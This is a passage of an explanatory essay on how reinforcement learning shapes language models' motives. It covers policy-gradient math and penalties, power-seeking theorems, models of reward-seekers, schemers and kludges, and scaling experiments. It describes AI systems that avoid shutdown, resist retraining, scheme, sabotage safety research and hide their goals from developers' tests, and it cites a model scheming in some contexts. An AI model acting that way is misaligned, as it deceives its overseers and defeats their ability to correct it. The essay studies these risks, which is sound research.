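The condition that real training most obviously fails to meet is exact gradients. An exact gradient includes a contribution from every possible answer, even one with a probability of one in a million. Real training estimates the gradient from the answers the model writes. If the good answer never appears among them, the update is zero under all three rules, as it was when all eight Fibonacci programs failed.

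A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, like the trash robot's accidental button press, has about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. Under plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.4 and one attempt per step, a single success multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 2.2, which cuts the average wait for the next success from a million attempts to about 450,000.

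Tasks with many steps make this worse. If a task needs 20 correct choices in a row and the model makes each one with probability 1/4, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Agarwal and colleagues prove a version of this for a long chain of states with a reward only at the end, where even the exact gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain, although the policy is far from optimal. They add that gradient estimates from random exploration will be zero.

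The limited exploration that may keep Turner's robot away from the reward button therefore applies equally to useful behaviours that the developer wants.

### Prompts that finish at different times

The theorems' least realistic requirement is that the policy store a separate logit for every action in every state. Such a policy is a lookup table, and what it learns in one state carries over to another only where one state leads to the next. The theorems therefore guarantee that each entry eventually becomes correct, but not that the entries reflect a common goal.

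The policy gradient equations show what an unfinished run can look like. Suppose a policy trains on two prompts at once, starting with a 10 percent chance of passing the first and a 0.1 percent chance of passing the second. After 50 units of plain policy gradient, it passes the first 99 percent of the time and the second 0.11 percent of the time. Its average reward is 0.49 because it has learned one prompt and barely started on the other. This fits the idea that stopping short makes a model's behaviour vary from one context to the next.

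More training would remove this unevenness by filling in the rest of the table, but a complete lookup table still has no goal.

A neural network shares its weights across prompts, so learning on one can help or hurt on another. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, simulated a simple case. Their policy had 100 actions and computed its logits as a linear function of ten numbers describing the context, so all contexts shared the same parameters. They trained it on contexts where it succeeded between 20 and 80 percent of the time and then tracked 500 random contexts. Sharing parameters spread the learning to some of these, which improved quickly, while others didn't improve at all. Contexts improved faster when the updates worked about as well for them as for the training contexts. A large network might spread learning more widely, but these results don't show how much.

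### Results for language models

Suk and Duan's main theorems cover any model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, provided that small changes to the weights change its probabilities smoothly. The model does not need a separate logit for each action. For a single prompt, they prove that one training step changes the log-odds of success (the quantity that *z* stands for in the two-action example) by roughly the step size times a measure of how well the update points towards correct answers. The error is proportional to the square of the step size.

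If the updates keep pointing in the right direction and the steps are small enough, the success rate rises towards 100 percent. This guarantee requires a starting success rate above zero. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a language model formally meets the requirement for any answer it could write. But as with the one-in-a-million answer, this helps little if the answer never turns up in training.

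Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update points in the right direction, yet a fixed step size that is too large drives the success rate to zero. This happens because wrong answers may vary much more than right ones, and large steps amplify the effect of that variation. More training then moves the policy further from the optimum. Suk and Duan also find that the safe step size shrinks in proportion to the failure rate as the model improves, while GRPO's steps shrink more slowly. They suggest this may explain why GRPO runs often level off below 100 percent. If this hypothesis is right, some of the shortfall in current models comes from the optimizer's settings and would remain however long training ran. In three GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter math model, the relationship between accumulated progress and accuracy had the shape their theory predicts.

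Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, treat a language model as first picking a reasoning pattern, such as checking each step as it goes or checking only at the end, and then producing an answer. In their model, each pattern has a fixed success rate, and training changes only how often the language model picks it.

They prove that training converges on the most successful pattern, at a speed that depends heavily on the starting model. If the starting model's accuracy is higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best, convergence is quick. If the second-best pattern also has a higher success rate than the starting model's accuracy, the model may favor that pattern first. The delay before it switches to the best pattern can grow faster than exponentially as that pattern's initial share gets smaller. This is the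 same trap as in the three-action example, with ways of reasoning in place of single actions.

Chen and colleagues also compared real models before and after reinforcement learning on number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics. The trained models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes hardly changed. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses patterns it already learned in pretraining. But a language model sorted most of the answers into patterns, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the categories need further validation.

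If training mainly reweights habits, a run that stops early leaves a mixture of habits, and a longer run leaves fewer habits for each type of question. But the theorem treats each question separately. The policy can converge on checking every step for one question and on guessing and correcting for another, because each question has its own most successful pattern. Full convergence would then produce a kludge that earns the maximum reward by using different habits for different questions.

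### Adding the brakes

Weight decay and the KL penalty change where training ends, as well as how fast it gets there. Weight decay is easiest to add to the two-action example as a pull on the logit difference:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2p(1-p) - \lambda z$$

With λ = 0.01, the reward gradient and the decay balance at a *z* of about 3.9, which keeps *p* near 0.98. With λ = 0.1, *p* stays near 0.88. Longer training can't close the gap, because the reward gradient shrinks as *p* approaches 1 while the decay term grows with *z*. Even a loose bound on the logits rules out the exact optimum, since a softmax policy reaches *p* = 1 only when *z* is infinite. But the shortfall can be very small, and a policy whose *z* can't exceed 10 can still reach a *p* of 0.99995.

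The example is misleading about early training, because decay pushes a negative *z* up towards zero, which helps the rare action. With λ = 0.01, a policy that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of taking that action reaches a coin flip in about 135 units, compared with 500,000 without decay. We shouldn't expect this speedup in a language model, where decay acts on the network's weights, which determine the logits only through many layers of computation. A *z* of zero still gives a coin flip between two sensible programs, but a network whose weights are all zero has lost everything it learned in pretraining. Decay therefore pulls a network away from its starting model as well as from the reward optimum, and the arithmetic here can't predict which behaviours it weakens first.

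The KL penalty pulls towards the starting model by design. Chen and colleagues prove that the rule already given for the best policy under this penalty, with its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, also holds for choices between reasoning patterns. For two actions with a reward gap of 1, it takes a simpler form:

$$z^* = z_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting logit difference, and reward can raise it by at most 1/β under the penalty. With a starting probability of 0.01 and β = 0.2, the shift is 5, which moves *z* from −4.6 to 0.4 and gives the passing program a probability of about 0.6. If the starting probability is one in a million, the same penalty limits the final probability to 0.00015. A KL penalty thus caps rare behaviours much more severely than common ones, whether the rare behaviour is a clever proof or a way of cheating. The cap disappears when β is small. Chen and colleagues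 mention 0.001 as a typical value, which allows a shift of 1,000, so the best policy under the penalty is practically indistinguishable from the reward optimum for any starting probability in these examples.

A third kind of penalty, the entropy bonus, rewards randomness. Mei and colleagues show that it makes training converge exponentially fast, but to a policy that is slightly too random. With a bonus of 0.2, the two-action policy ends with a 0.993 probability of choosing the better action, whatever its starting probability.

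A model with a *p* of 0.6 might thus have reached that value in two different ways. Without a penalty, a policy that started at 0.01 passes through 0.6 after 55 units of training, when it is changing at almost its fastest rate. Under the KL penalty, training settles at 0.6. Ten more units would take the first policy above 0.9, while the second would stay at 0.6.

### Theorems about optimal agents

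Some of the best-known arguments for expecting trained agents to be dangerous also begin with optimal policies. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the main result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In an interview about the paper on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Turner and the host describe power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The theorem shows that in environments with certain symmetries, where one choice leaves the agent with more possible outcomes than another, the optimal policy for most reward functions makes the choice that keeps more options open.

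The proof is essentially a count. Suppose an agent can either shut down or reach one of three other outcomes by staying on. Four different reward values can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so an optimal agent stays on in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases. In the interview, Turner drew the strong conclusion that very few objectives would lead to a non-catastrophic outcome if an AI maximized them over everything it could bring about.

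The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't cover a trained model that falls short of the optimum. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) largely extends the argument to such models by replacing optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function used in training, can redirect it to other outcomes. If every setting that leads to shutdown has several rearranged counterparts that lead to staying on, then most settings lead to staying on.

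In the example with four outcomes, an agent that finds the best outcome only 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random is far from optimal. But it still stays on 87 percent of the time in the 18 orders where shutdown isn't the best outcome, and 40 percent of the time in the other 6. Like an optimal agent, it is more likely than not to stay on in 18 of the 24 orders.

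The weaker condition also makes the conclusion weaker. An agent that picks among the four outcomes at random stays on three times in four, because staying on leads to three of them. So the theorem can apply to a bundle of heuristics with no plan to avoid shutdown, and it gives no reason to think the agent would resist someone who tried to switch it off. Developers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling values among outcomes, so they can pick ones that favor shutdown, if training then produces the behavior they asked for.

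Whether an under-optimized policy is retargetable depends on how far training has overcome the starting model's habits. In the two-action example, the policy initially takes action A with probability 0.01 and action B otherwise. After 50 units of training, it takes B 84 percent of the time if A was rewarded and 99.5 percent of the time if B was. The starting model still determines what it mostly does, so the theorem's condition fails. After 60 units, the policy rewarded for A takes it 89 percent of the time, so the reward now determines what it mostly does. Getting to 99.9 percent would take about 500 more units. In this example, stopping short blocks the power-seeking argument only until the policy takes the rewarded action about half the time, and a policy still 11 percentage points below the optimum is already retargetable.

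## Models of what more training selects for

Policy gradient equations describe how an action's probability changes, but not the motive behind the action. A coding model can earn the same score out of habit, for the sake of reward, or in pursuit of a long-term goal, so a theory of what longer training produces also has to predict which motives produce the rewarded behaviour.

### Selection by behaviour

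Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed such a theory in December 2025 in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that affects its actions, sometimes only in particular contexts. The trash robot's rule for grabbing trash is an example. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it, and it gains influence when the actions it causes earn reward. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation, or X-seeker, if it favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to an outcome X.

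A diagram of causes and effects can help predict which motivations gain influence during training. In one example, a coding model's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades answers. Higher reward gives more influence to the patterns responsible for it, and the patterns with influence at the end of training drive the model's behaviour in use. One can then add any motivation to the diagram and ask whether a model that pursued it competently would raise its own reward. A model motivated to pass only the correctly written tests does fairly well, but it would earn more if it also satisfied faulty tests and scored well with the reward model.

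Whether training strengthens a motivation can depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model wants a large number in the log file that records its rewards. While it can get one only by passing tests, this motivation leads to reward, and training strengthens it. If the model learns to edit the log file directly, it can get a large number there without changing the reward that training uses, so the motivation no longer leads to reward. A longer run that makes the model more capable can therefore select against a motivation that it strengthened earlier.

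The prediction depends on both the diagram and what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These are all the influences other than reward that make a motivation more or less likely, such as the habits a model acquires in pretraining. They compare the combination to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

### Three ways to earn the maximum

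Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motivation that can earn the most reward possible under their diagram: fitness-seekers, schemers and optimal kludges.

Fitness-seekers want influence over the deployed model's behaviour, or something that leads fairly directly to it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker. Another kind, the influence-seeker, will give up reward if that helps it survive. The two would behave differently in an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, while an influence-seeker would decline because accepting would lead the developers to retrain or discard the model.

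Schemers want something that deployment would make possible. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future needs power to make them, so it scores well in training in order to be deployed and gain that power. Schemers may fall a little short of the maximum reward, because they have reasons to do things that lower their reward, such as sabotaging safety research. Their goals can also vary by context. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others. These results would also fit a model that always cares about both, but they make it easy to imagine a model that plans far ahead in each context without ranking outcomes consistently across contexts.

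In an optimal kludge, several motivations together reach the maximum reward. The model may always want to satisfy faulty tests, though this affects its behaviour only when a faulty test is present, or it may care about something only in certain contexts. Because a narrow motivation has to correlate with reward only in the situations it covers, far more motivations qualify, including fixed rules and habits that don't aim at any outcome.

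Even a fitness-seeker might not act as a single agent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from January 2026, describes a model in which each action aims only at the credit that action will receive. When every action in a task shares one final reward, as is standard for language models, such a model behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker. But training algorithms often limit how far a single update can change an action's probability, which can give different actions in the same task slightly different incentives. The model's earlier and later actions could then work towards different ends, even if the model responded precisely to its incentives.

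### Whether narrow motivations survive

Mallen and Shlegeris's main reason to expect a kludge to weaken as training continues is that narrow motivations do badly in situations they don't cover. Suppose the coding model has learned to write recursive functions and to copy expected answers out of test files, and its next task is to speed up a database, where neither habit helps. If the model can work out that the grader measures running time, and sometimes tries to work out what the grader measures, the attempts in which it does so will score best. The update then strengthens that habit, and each unfamiliar task after it can do the same, as in Turner's point about varied tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to pretraining, where language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing text because a general pattern helps on many more passages.

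Besides variety, this requires the model to already know what would earn reward in the new situation and to act on that knowledge often enough for reward to reinforce it.

The incentives also have to vary, not just the tasks. If a thousand programming tasks are all graded by tests, the model has the same incentive in each one, so a small kludge could still earn the maximum reward. Narrow habits are also faster, because the model can act on them without first working out what the grader will reward. Mallen and Shlegeris add that commercial pressure requires coherent behaviour only in the situations that occur in training, evaluation and use.

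### What unfinished training leaves in place

Mallen and Shlegeris also write that "AIs are unlikely to be trained to optimal behavior". They therefore treat the reward a motivation earns as crucial, but not decisive, to its chances of being selected. Motivations that earn less than the maximum reward, including intended ones such as following instructions, can keep a lot of influence.

This part of their account comes closest to the claim that stopping short preserves incoherence, but it supports that claim only for some priors. They note in a footnote that enough selection eventually overwhelms the habits from pretraining, while other priors persist. One persistent prior disfavors schemers. A schemer may only need to get reward in training, so the circuits that connect reward to its long-term plan go unused and may decay, leaving a plain reward-seeker. More training gives those circuits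 longer to decay. So a short run preserves whatever pretraining supplied, which may be inconsistent habits or a fairly consistent character.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* gives much more weight to that character. On this account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, and later training mostly refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. If so, an under-optimized model could already be quite coherent, because it is playing a coherent character. Anthropic is unsure how long this will stay true. Developers substantially scaled up post-training during 2025, and Anthropic worries that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like personas.

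The order of events in training can also matter. If graders catch and penalize a trick a few times early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model won't be very helpful if training depends this strongly on its history, because they treat all of training as one typical episode.

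Developers also select between models by testing each one and, if they find something they don't like, changing the training and trying again. A blatant reward-seeker may do well in reinforcement learning but fail these tests, so this selection works against it. The same selection favors schemers and influence-seekers, which have a reason to look good in tests. More training effort can therefore produce a model that is better at hiding its goals.

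Readers of the essay objected that it leaves out reflection, the possibility that a model changes its goals by thinking about them. Mallen later agreed that this omission matters and that reflection might even be the main source of AI motivations. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model that mostly wants reward on its current task, but also has a weak long-term goal, may drift towards the long-term goal when it thinks about its values, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to preserve that want for later. If that is right, a model could become more coherent after deployment without more reinforcement learning, and stopping training early would not prevent this.

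### Which goal training lands on

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, like Turner, thinks the structure of training doesn't settle whether a model will want reward. But he thinks goals close to reward deserve extra weight, because developers can expose goals that conflict with getting it. If a model is curious, for example, they can give it tasks on which following its curiosity reduces its reward, and the updates will weaken the curiosity.

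How much further training weakens a motivation that lowers reward depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room that training leaves for a model to perform less than optimally. In one of his examples, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and it ends up wanting both reward and gold things in general. On a task with gold cupcakes nearby, it wastes time on the cupcakes and earns less reward. With a lot of slack, the model keeps both motivations. With little slack, the updates gradually remove its interest in cupcakes, and he expects this pressure to produce purer motivations over time.

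This supports the claim that under-optimization preserves incoherence, but only where the training tasks reveal the conflict. Reducing slack makes no difference if every gold object in training is a coin. Carlsmith considers mixed motivations a fairly plausible outcome.

Carlsmith also analyses what happens when a model first understands that it is in training and what its training rewards. At that point its goal probably earns less than the maximum reward, and further updates will push it towards a goal that earns more. He asks which such goal is nearest, meaning which requires the least change to the network. More of the candidates lead to scheming, since almost any ambitious long-term goal can motivate it. He compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. Any given Mexican restaurant may be as close to your house as any given Chinese one, but the nearest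 restaurant is probably Chinese.

There are two main reasons to doubt that more training would turn a model into a schemer. First, gradient descent moves in tiny steps, and each step has to raise reward. Making a goal slightly more long-term may bring none of the benefits of scheming, in which case no step leads in that direction. Second, earlier training has already pointed the model roughly at the intended task. For example, a model that pursues round gold things needs only a small correction to pursue gold coins.

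The second consideration is stronger if the model starts as a kludge. Carlsmith imagines a tangle of heuristics, impulses and patterns of attention, all loosely directed at the current task. To turn it into a schemer, training would have to redirect the whole tangle towards the distant future and build the reasoning that connects that future to the present reward. It is easier to adjust the tangle so that it does the current task better. On this view, longer training may improve an incoherent model's performance without making it more coherent.

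All of this assumes that the path training takes affects the final model. Carlsmith notes that if gradient descent reliably favors one kind of model, for example because it is simpler or faster, then enough training will produce that kind from any starting point. The history of a run would then matter only if the run stopped early. He discusses how a schemer might gradually become a reward-seeker, whose reasoning is shorter, or how a reward-seeker might become a schemer with a simpler goal.

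### A toy model of reward-seeking

Verbal arguments can't settle how fast a general motivation would overtake narrow ones. *Physics of RL*, an essay published in March 2026, turns the question into equations. Its author sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. *P* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, and *S* is the average reward such attempts earn. *L*, the local skill, is the average reward of all the other attempts, which rely on habits suited to that particular task. The expected reward is

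$$J = PS + (1-P)L$$

Each of the three quantities depends on its own adjustable number, *z* for *P*, *s* for *S* and *ℓ* for *L*, through the same S-shaped function, called a sigmoid, that linked *p* to *z* in the two-action example. The slope of *P* is therefore again *P*(1 − *P*). Training moves each number in proportion to its effect on *J*, which gives three equations:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a_P\,P(1-P)(S-L)$$

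$$\frac{ds}{dt} = a_S\,P\,S(1-S) \qquad\quad \frac{d\ell}{dt} = a_L\,(1-P)\,L(1-L)$$

The constants $a_P$, $a_S$ and $a_L$ are learning rates, which the author calls learnabilities. In the equation for *z*, reward-seeking becomes more common only while it earns more reward than the local habits do. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Both skills can reach 1, so a model can attain the maximum reward with or without thinking about reward.

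In an example with a single task and all three learning rates equal to 1, the model starts out reasoning about reward in 1 percent of its attempts. Those attempts earn 0.5 on average, and the others earn 0.3. But the local skill gets nearly all the practice, so it improves quickly and catches up with the reward-seeking skill after about 3.7 units of time. Over that period, *P* rises only from 1 percent to about 1.004 percent. After that the local habits earn more, so *P* starts to fall. By the time the local skill reaches 0.99, after about 113 units, *P* is down to roughly 0.7 percent, leaving the model near the maximum reward while it almost never reasons about reward.

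Reward-seeking can still win on a single task in two ways. It can start with a large enough advantage, if the local habits improve slowly, or the reward-seeking skill can improve much faster for the same amount of practice. The rarer reward-seeking is, the larger that difference in speed has to be. If both skills start at 0.3 and *P* is 1 percent, the local skill gets 99 times as much practice, so $a_S$ has to be 99 times as large as $a_L$ just for the two to keep pace.

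Adding tasks changes the result when learning transfers between them. Suppose many tasks have the same starting numbers, and the habit of reasoning about reward and the skill of doing it well transfer perfectly between them, while local skills don't transfer at all. The updates from all the tasks then add up for *P* and *S* but not for *L*. With 1,000 tasks, $a_P$ and $a_S$ are effectively 1,000. At the start, *z* rises at 1.98 per unit of time and *ℓ* at 0.21, whereas on a single task *z* rose at 0.002. Reward-seeking makes up more than half of all attempts after about a third of a unit of time, when the local skill has moved only from 0.30 to 0.31.

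| Number of tasks | Reward-seeking attempts after 3 units | After 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | over 95% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

The essay's central result is a scaling law in which reward-seeking needs more tasks to win the rarer it is at the start. The relationship is close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The essay also simulates tasks that differ from one another, representing them as points in a space and letting learning transfer more between nearby points. The pattern is qualitatively the same as long as reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. Developers can't use these simulations to estimate how many tasks would be dangerous, because the essay rescales each one to make the transition fall in a convenient range.

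### What stopping early changes

The scaling law describes training run to convergence, so it leaves out the overall time scale, but real runs end after a finite time. With 100 tasks, a developer who stops after 3 units of time has a model that rarely reasons about reward and earns an average of about 0.47. If training continues for two more units, the model reasons about reward almost every time. Stopping early in that run therefore preserves a collection of local habits.

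With 1,000 tasks, reward-seeking is already the majority strategy when average reward is about 0.6, well short of the maximum of 1. With a single task, the length of the training run makes almost no difference, because the local habits dominate throughout. In this model, therefore, one can infer little about a policy's strategy from how far it falls short of the reward optimum without also knowing how varied the training was.

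The author warns against taking the details seriously and lists several assumptions as probably unrealistic. These are that each attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that a single number represents the tendency to seek reward, and that learning transferred from different tasks simply adds up. Another is that the reward-seeking and local skills develop separately, although a model that has become a better programmer would presumably also write better programs when thinking about the grader. The author expects that correcting this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. In the single-task example, a reward-seeking skill that improved along with the local one might never have lost its lead.

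Some omissions point the other way. Readers suggested adding a penalty for reasoning about reward, since improving the local habit may be easier on any one task. The author's claim that reward-seeking always does well in training ignores penalties for long reasoning. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. The equations apply to any general strategy that helps on enough tasks, and the author makes this point about instrumental power-seeking. So training on varied tasks favours whatever strategy transfers best, which may not be reward-seeking.

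No experiment has yet confirmed that the equations describe a real training run. The author thinks existing runs are too complicated to test them on and proposes small experiments in which researchers would set the starting advantage and measure how much each skill transfers. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 reasoned more about how tasks are graded late in reinforcement learning than early on, which is the kind of trend the model would predict. But one run can't show whether the length or the variety of the training was responsible.

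### Length and variety

Training can be scaled up in at least two ways, by lengthening the run or by adding more varied tasks, and in this toy model the two can have opposite effects. More time on one task entrenches the local habits, while more tasks favour the strategy that transfers, provided that training lasts long enough to develop it.

Training on more tasks also leaves less training for each one. The 113 units that bring the local skill to 0.99 on a single task come to only 0.113 units per task when spread over 1,000 tasks. At that point the model reasons about reward in about 1.4 percent of attempts and earns an average of 0.31, barely more than at the start. With about three times as many attempts, reward-seeking takes over. A developer who adds tasks without adding attempts would thus get a model that is far from the reward optimum and still relies mostly on local habits. If the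 developer later extended the same run, the model's motives could change within a small part of the total training time.

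## Experiments with longer training and wider exploration

Several groups have extended real training runs or sampled far more answers from trained models than training does, and measured how often the answers were correct. Their results show the shortfall in reward fairly directly, but only hint at the habits or goals behind it.

### Pass rate and computing time

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how reward rises with training. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.) Most of their runs trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 steps they gave the model 1,000 problems that it hadn't trained on, let it try each one 16 times, and recorded the pass rate. Apart from an early phase of about 1,500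 GPU-hours, the results follow a curve that is S-shaped when computing time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the computing time spent so far, $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point and $R_0$ is the pass rate before training. *A* is the fitted ceiling where the curve flattens out, so $A - R_0$ is the total improvement this way of training can produce. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which the model has made half of that improvement. *B* sets how steep the curve is. Making 80 percent of the improvement takes four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ if *B* is 1, and twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ if *B* is 2.

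For their standard recipe, ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1.92. The table below rounds *B* to 2 and assumes, for illustration, a starting pass rate of 0.21.

| Computing time | Share of the achievable gain | Pass rate | Gap to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 50% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 2 × midpoint | 80% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 4 × midpoint | 94% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
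| 10 × midpoint | 99% | 0.61 | under 0.01 |

The shortfall from a pass rate of 1 has two parts. The gap between the pass rate and the ceiling shrinks with more of the same training and is nearly closed at ten times the midpoint. The gap between the ceiling and a perfect pass rate is 0.39 in every row, and on this curve no amount of further training reduces it.

In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the same model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 7,400 steps, with larger batches. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 0.645. By that curve, the model finished with about 98 percent of its achievable gain, at most 1.5 percentage points below the ceiling. The ceiling was more than 35 points below a perfect score, so short training explains very little of the model's under-optimization.

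The figures come from problems outside the training set, but the reward optimum applies to the training tasks. So 0.39 is an estimate of the shortfall and may be too high.

### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the details of the training method, or recipe. The clearest example is numerical precision. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, one group of processors writes the answers while another updates the weights. Each update depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two groups compute for the same text, and these differ slightly because the groups run different software. Computing the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers on both sides reduces the mismatch. On the baseline recipe, this change alone raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same reward, problems and starting model.

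The effect of the fix depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed it from the complete ScaleRL recipe, the same model's ceiling barely changed, probably because other components already prevented the instability the fix addresses. On a larger model, removing it did hurt. Ceilings varied by about 0.015 across repeated runs of one recipe, so the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 is too large to be noise.

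Some training choices raise the ceiling but slow progress toward it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling to 0.645 but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to about 11,300 GPU-hours. The fitted curves put the standard recipe at 70 percent of its achievable gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and the long-answer recipe at 12 percent, so a developer with that budget would choose the standard recipe despite its lower ceiling.

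Other recipes get worse with longer training. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers exceeded the length limit.

Limited exploration probably explains part of the gap between the ceiling and a perfect score. ScaleRL drops any problem on which all 16 attempts fail. If the model solves a problem on average once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 is less than 2 percent.

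### Whether a run reveals its ceiling

A ceiling fitted to part of a run is a projection, and it depends on the type of curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to their longest run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

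Shorter runs leave more room for doubt. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, for 200 steps. They did this once on mathematics problems and once on a mixture of mathematics and coding. To each run they fitted both the S-shaped curve and a simpler log-linear one:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

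Under the log-linear formula, every doubling of computing time adds the same amount to the score. $B_{\text{lin}}$ sets that amount, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the point where the line crosses the starting score. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the line for the mathematics run rises about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of steps doubles. The formula must eventually fail, because scores can't exceed 100 percent.

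Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and S-shaped curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues then trained both models to step 350, extending the computing time to nearly twice the fitted range. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The mixed run began to level off, and the S-shaped curve fit it better on average. Predictions for coding and planning benchmarks were much less reliable than those for mathematics.

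Cheng and colleagues write that the plateau usually lies "far beyond the reach of most compute-constrained RL training". If they are right, most small runs stop well short of the ceiling, and nobody can estimate that ceiling with much confidence. For example, on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, their fitted ceiling for the mixed run was 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in steps.

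They also explain why both formulas fit. In a simplified model with one training question, the probability of choosing a method that works follows almost the same equation as in the two-action example. They prove that both formulas closely approximate a short enough stretch of that process. A good fit over a limited range is therefore weak evidence about what happens beyond it.

Other work from 2026 also uses the log-linear form. Cheng and colleagues report that Tan, Geng and colleagues studied how mathematical reasoning improves jointly with model size, data and compute, while Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, related the return on reinforcement learning compute to the preceding pretraining. Meta's April 2026 report on its commercial model Muse Spark describes log-linear gains in training scores as the number of steps grows. If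 Muse Spark's score was still rising by the same amount with each doubling of steps, its training hadn't reached a plateau within the range Meta described.

### Many attempts at the same problem

A model's average pass rate doesn't show how many problems it can solve with more tries, so researchers also measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A problem that the model solves in 1 percent of attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but it has a 92 percent chance of counting towards pass@256.

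Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then overtook them on all the benchmarks. During one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

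Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at producing solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. After training, more problems had a pass rate near 100 percent, but more also had a pass rate of exactly zero. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems.

The comparison also gives an estimate of how much potential training leaves unused. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 on new problems from the same collection stayed more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. A policy that reliably gave the best of the starting model's 256 answers would close that gap without learning any new method. Faulty derivations that end in the right number inflate pass@256 a little. But when the researchers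 read the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems the starting model had solved, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25.

Wider exploration during training, with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, improved pass@k only slightly, and the starting model still scored higher at large *k*. Khatri and colleagues also varied the attempts per problem between 8 and 32, keeping the total number of answers in each step fixed, and their curves hardly changed. But 32 attempts are few compared with the thousands that a rare solution might need.

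*ProRL* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies beyond those of the starting model. The training included a KL penalty, policy resets and measures to keep the answers varied. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the starting model, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

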